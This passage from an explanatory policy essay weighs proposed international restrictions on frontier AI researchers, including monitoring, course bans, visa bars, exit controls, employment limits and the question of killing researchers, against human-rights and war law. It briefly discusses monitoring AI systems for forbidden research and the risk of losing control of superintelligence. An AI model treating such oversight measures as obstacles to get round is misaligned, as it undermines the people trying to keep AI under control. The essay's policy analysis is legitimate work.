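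Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse the system for authoritarian purposes, but argue that the present course is worse because whoever controlled a superintelligence might gain unrivalled power. If they are right, some monitoring is easier to justify, but each method still has to contribute something that a milder one would not.

### Other proposals and their critics

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) shows that the institute was still promoting its draft that May. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called in June for a verifiable international way to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. In July the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

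Others would leave research alone. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposed relying mainly on limits on computing power and strict legal liability for developers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in October 2023 that regulating AI research and development was "incredibly counterproductive". He also thought debate about existential risk was premature.

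LeCun's objection is persuasive if dangerous systems are a long way off, because a ban would then sacrifice useful work for little safety. People who fear such systems but oppose research limits would have to keep lowering the cap on training. If training efficiency tripled each year, a cap of 10^24 operations would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10^22 after four years to offer the same protection. By then it would affect university laboratories and small companies that had no part in the race. Otherwise, they would have to accept that the agreement would work for only a few years, which may be enough for those who think the safety problems can be solved in that time.

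### How AI expertise differs from nuclear expertise

Scher and colleagues draw many of their precedents from nuclear weapons, including the American law that makes information on weapon design secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. The nuclear comparison fits restrictions on data centres better than restrictions on people.

| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who matter | Hundreds of important staff in one programme, on Tobey's estimate | About 5,000 technical staff at leading companies, on MIRI's estimate |
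| Main employer | The state | Private companies |
| Publication | Secret by default | Many papers, much code and some models are public |
| Civilian use | Power and medicine, but little for weapon design itself | The same model can serve a hospital, a software company or an army |
| What inspectors can find | Uranium, enrichment plants and test sites | Large data centres, but not every small cluster |
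| Work done by AI systems | Not a central part of past programmes | A growing share, by developers' own accounts |

The estimate of 5,000 depends on who is counted. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors named in the technical reports of six leading models, then allowed for companies that publish no such lists. They think only hundreds of people are critical to frontier work, but estimate that about 70,000 attend the main AI conferences and that millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge. A government could interview the few thousand people closest to frontier work, but not everyone who might have a good idea, and Scher and colleagues worry that a small group might find an approach that needs far fewer chips.

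Private employment makes leading AI researchers easier to locate, because companies list them as authors and compete publicly to hire them. It also gives them more to lose than nuclear physicists in state laboratories had. Those physicists accepted secrecy as a condition of the job, whereas most AI researchers chose a field in which people publish, change employers and start companies.

Open publication weakens any attempt to deny knowledge that already exists. A state can still try to withhold tacit knowledge and methods that companies have not published. Scher notes that an algorithmic secret is often a small piece of knowledge and therefore hard to protect. An engineer can explain such a secret in a conversation, which makes it easier to transfer than a physical facility such as an enrichment plant.

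Restricting expertise does more harm in AI than in weapons work because AI has so many civilian uses. Few people outside the arms industry lose anything when a government restricts warhead design. A ban on more efficient training would also deny cheaper models to hospitals and schools that have no interest in superintelligence.

### Whether denying people still denies capability

Restrictions on specialists can work only if a project needs those specialists. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work. The figures come from one company, which has a commercial interest in seeming advanced and acknowledged using its own models to make the ratings. They are better evidence of rapid change inside Anthropic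 than of the exact share.

For now, automation may make the remaining experts more important. The Next Web reports that, by June, human code review had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Suppose that a project takes experts 100 days, and an AI system then does 26 days' worth of the work instantly. The project still takes 74 days, and losing the experts still stops it. (Anthropic's 26 per cent measures who leads the work, not how much time it takes, so this is only an illustration.)

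That advantage may not last. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes an Anthropic scenario in which a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. If an agreement kept 99 per cent of 20,000 researchers out of secret projects, the remaining 200 could staff two such companies. Scher expects a secret project to need only computing power once AI systems are good enough at research.

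The MIRI draft assumes that governments will act before that happens. It says that the systems of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of advancing research substantially on their own. If Anthropic's later figures are even roughly right, that assumption is weaker than it was, and so is the case for restricting researchers. A government that wanted to deny capability would gain more from protecting the weights of the best models and monitoring the chips that run them.

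Scher's claim that monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal objections than monitoring researchers is only partly true, because software that checks whether an AI system is doing forbidden research would also have to read what its users type. Inspectors would therefore need strict limits on what they may see and keep.

### Course bans

A ban on teaching interferes with academic freedom and freedom of expression, and the two leading powers have accepted different treaties on these subjects. China is bound by the Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which obliges states to respect the freedom indispensable for scientific research, but the United States is not. The Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects expression, binds the United States but not mainland China. An agreement that set out researchers' rights in its own text would avoid this mismatch.

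A ban on teaching a new, unpublished way to train powerful models cheaply might pass the human-rights proportionality test, if the danger is real and no milder rule would contain it. A ban on machine-learning courses would fail the test because it would achieve nothing when, according to Scher and colleagues, about 4.8 million people have already taken a single online course by Andrew Ng. Their draft agreement mostly restricts improvements, which should leave professors free to teach existing methods. But it also restricts distributed training, on which researchers have already published, and professors would need to know whether they could still assign those papers.

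American courts might object even to a narrow ban. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule, so nobody knows whether the Constitution allows the government to suppress dangerous ideas that private citizens have worked out for themselves. An AI agreement would probably raise that question again.

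### Visa bars

Under the draft, governments would normally try visa bans, sanctions and appeals to the Security Council before using force against a state or group that was building superintelligence. The draft does not specify whom the visa bans would cover. They could apply only to officials who run a forbidden project, which would be individual vetting, or to every computer scientist from the same country, which would be class-based exclusion. Class-based exclusion would be hard to defend before a Dutch court but not before an American one.

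A broad visa bar would also work against the agreement's purpose. The coalition's inspectors cannot monitor a talented researcher in a non-member state, but they could if she moved to a member state. Scher and colleagues recognise this for whistleblowers, to whom they would offer asylum. The same reasoning favours admitting other researchers from such states, with checks on the specific work they plan to do.

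### Exit controls

The MIRI draft obliges governments to "prevent" prohibited research. It does not require exit controls, but some governments might use that duty to justify travel bans like those China reportedly already imposes on its AI specialists. The reasoning in *Bartik* is a strong argument against such bans, since a researcher can e-mail an algorithm abroad.

An agreement with many members would also weaken the case for exit controls. If France and Japan both ban the same research, a French researcher who moves to Tokyo faces the same law and the same inspectors. Only a move to a state outside the agreement, or to a secret project, would create a new danger. A government with evidence that a particular person was about to join such a project could reasonably try to stop her, provided she could challenge the evidence promptly.

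### Employment limits

The research ban would end the jobs of many people at frontier companies, although the companies could keep selling existing models. The Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights protects the opportunity to earn a living by freely chosen work, but it does not entitle anyone to do a particular kind of research, so a state may ban a dangerous line of work. A rule that kept former frontier researchers out of all AI work would be much harder to defend, since it would stop them from building medical tools that the draft encourages.

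A DeepMind non-compete reportedly lasts up to a year on full salary, but the MIRI authors expect a halt to last much longer, potentially decades. They cite the science centre that paid former Soviet weapons scientists as a precedent for tracking researchers' employment. Their draft agreement would require governments to punish researchers but not to pay them, though the authors mention incentives as a useful addition.

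Governments could afford to pay these researchers. Giving all 5,000 leading researchers $500,000 a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, would cost $2.5 billion a year. Many would find other work and need less. Governments should make this offer before imposing any general limit on where researchers may work, because it is less intrusive and might keep people away from secret projects.

### Killing

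The proposals discussed here do not call for killing researchers. MIRI's proposal would allow force as a last resort against chips, facilities and other "assets directly enabling AI development". It cites the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as precedent without mentioning the scientists Israel killed in the same war. Negotiators could remove any doubt by stating that "assets" does not include people.

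In peacetime, article 6 of the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights would rule out killing a researcher unless she posed an imminent threat to life. An improved training algorithm that is still only an idea poses no such threat. During a war, she would lose protection only while taking a direct part in hostilities, and ordinary AI research is far from meeting the ICRC's three conditions for direct participation.

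Suppose a researcher at a private company has found a way to train models with a tenth of the computation. Her work falls short of the threshold of harm because a general improvement in training makes no particular harm likely, even if it adds to a serious long-term danger. Direct causation is missing because somebody else would still have to train a model, deploy it, and either lose control of it or use it against an enemy. The belligerent nexus is also missing because she is building the system for customers, and it might endanger everyone, including her own country.

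Schmitt's wider test would probably protect her too, because her work is not indispensable to any use of force against the enemy. But an engineer who adjusts an AI system during a particular cyberattack on an enemy's air defences is taking a direct part in hostilities because of his role in the attack, and this would be true even if his software contained no AI.

Bombing a data centre could harm the people inside it. Under the draft, states should minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". This wording is looser than the rule of proportionality in attack, which has no exception for mission requirements, although the draft also requires each use of force to be proportionate. The members also cannot give one another permission to bomb a state that never joined, because Article 103 of the UN Charter ranks the Charter's ban on force above any such agreement.

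The case for confining researchers, or even killing some, rests on the size of the possible loss. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. Among eight billion people, that is an expected loss of 800 million lives, before counting future generations. Someone who accepts this estimate is not being callous in asking why the rights of 5,000 researchers should come first. But a restriction has to be judged by how much it reduces the risk, and detaining one engineer would not remove all of it. Others may make the same discovery, and her colleagues may move their work into secret laboratories where inspectors cannot see it. The killings in Iran caused no measurable delay, even in a much smaller field. States also agreed not to suspend the right to life even in a public emergency, because that is when governments are most likely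 to overestimate what a killing will achieve. A real danger of extinction can justify strict limits on chips, training and dangerous research, which apply to what people do, without making the researchers legitimate targets.

### Banning an activity or a nationality

A ban on a dangerous experiment would apply equally to American, Iranian and Chinese researchers, and any of them could comply by working on something else. The Dutch rule of 2008 applied to Iranians because of their nationality, so changing their research would not have exempted them.

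The kind of rule that makes sense depends on what a government fears. If it fears that China will overtake it, keeping Chinese researchers out has some logic, though it may send them to work for China. If it fears that superintelligence would be dangerous whoever built it, a nationality ban leaves most of the danger in place, because it lets everyone else continue the work. The MIRI paper takes the second view, so its ban on an activity fits its reasons for wanting an agreement.

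A neutral rule can still be too broad. After the Dutch stopped singling out Iranians, their list of sensitive fields shrank and later grew to include whole disciplines. An AI agreement that banned "machine learning research" would treat everyone alike and still be disproportionate. Officials could also enforce a narrow rule unequally, for instance by interviewing mainly researchers with Chinese names.

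The MIRI draft would also treat states unequally. At least at first, the United States and China would conduct the interviews, supply the auditors and hold the vetoes. A researcher in Brazil would have to answer questions from two foreign governments under rules that her own government had no vote on. Brazil could reasonably ask for its own inspectors and a say in what counts as prohibited research before agreeing.
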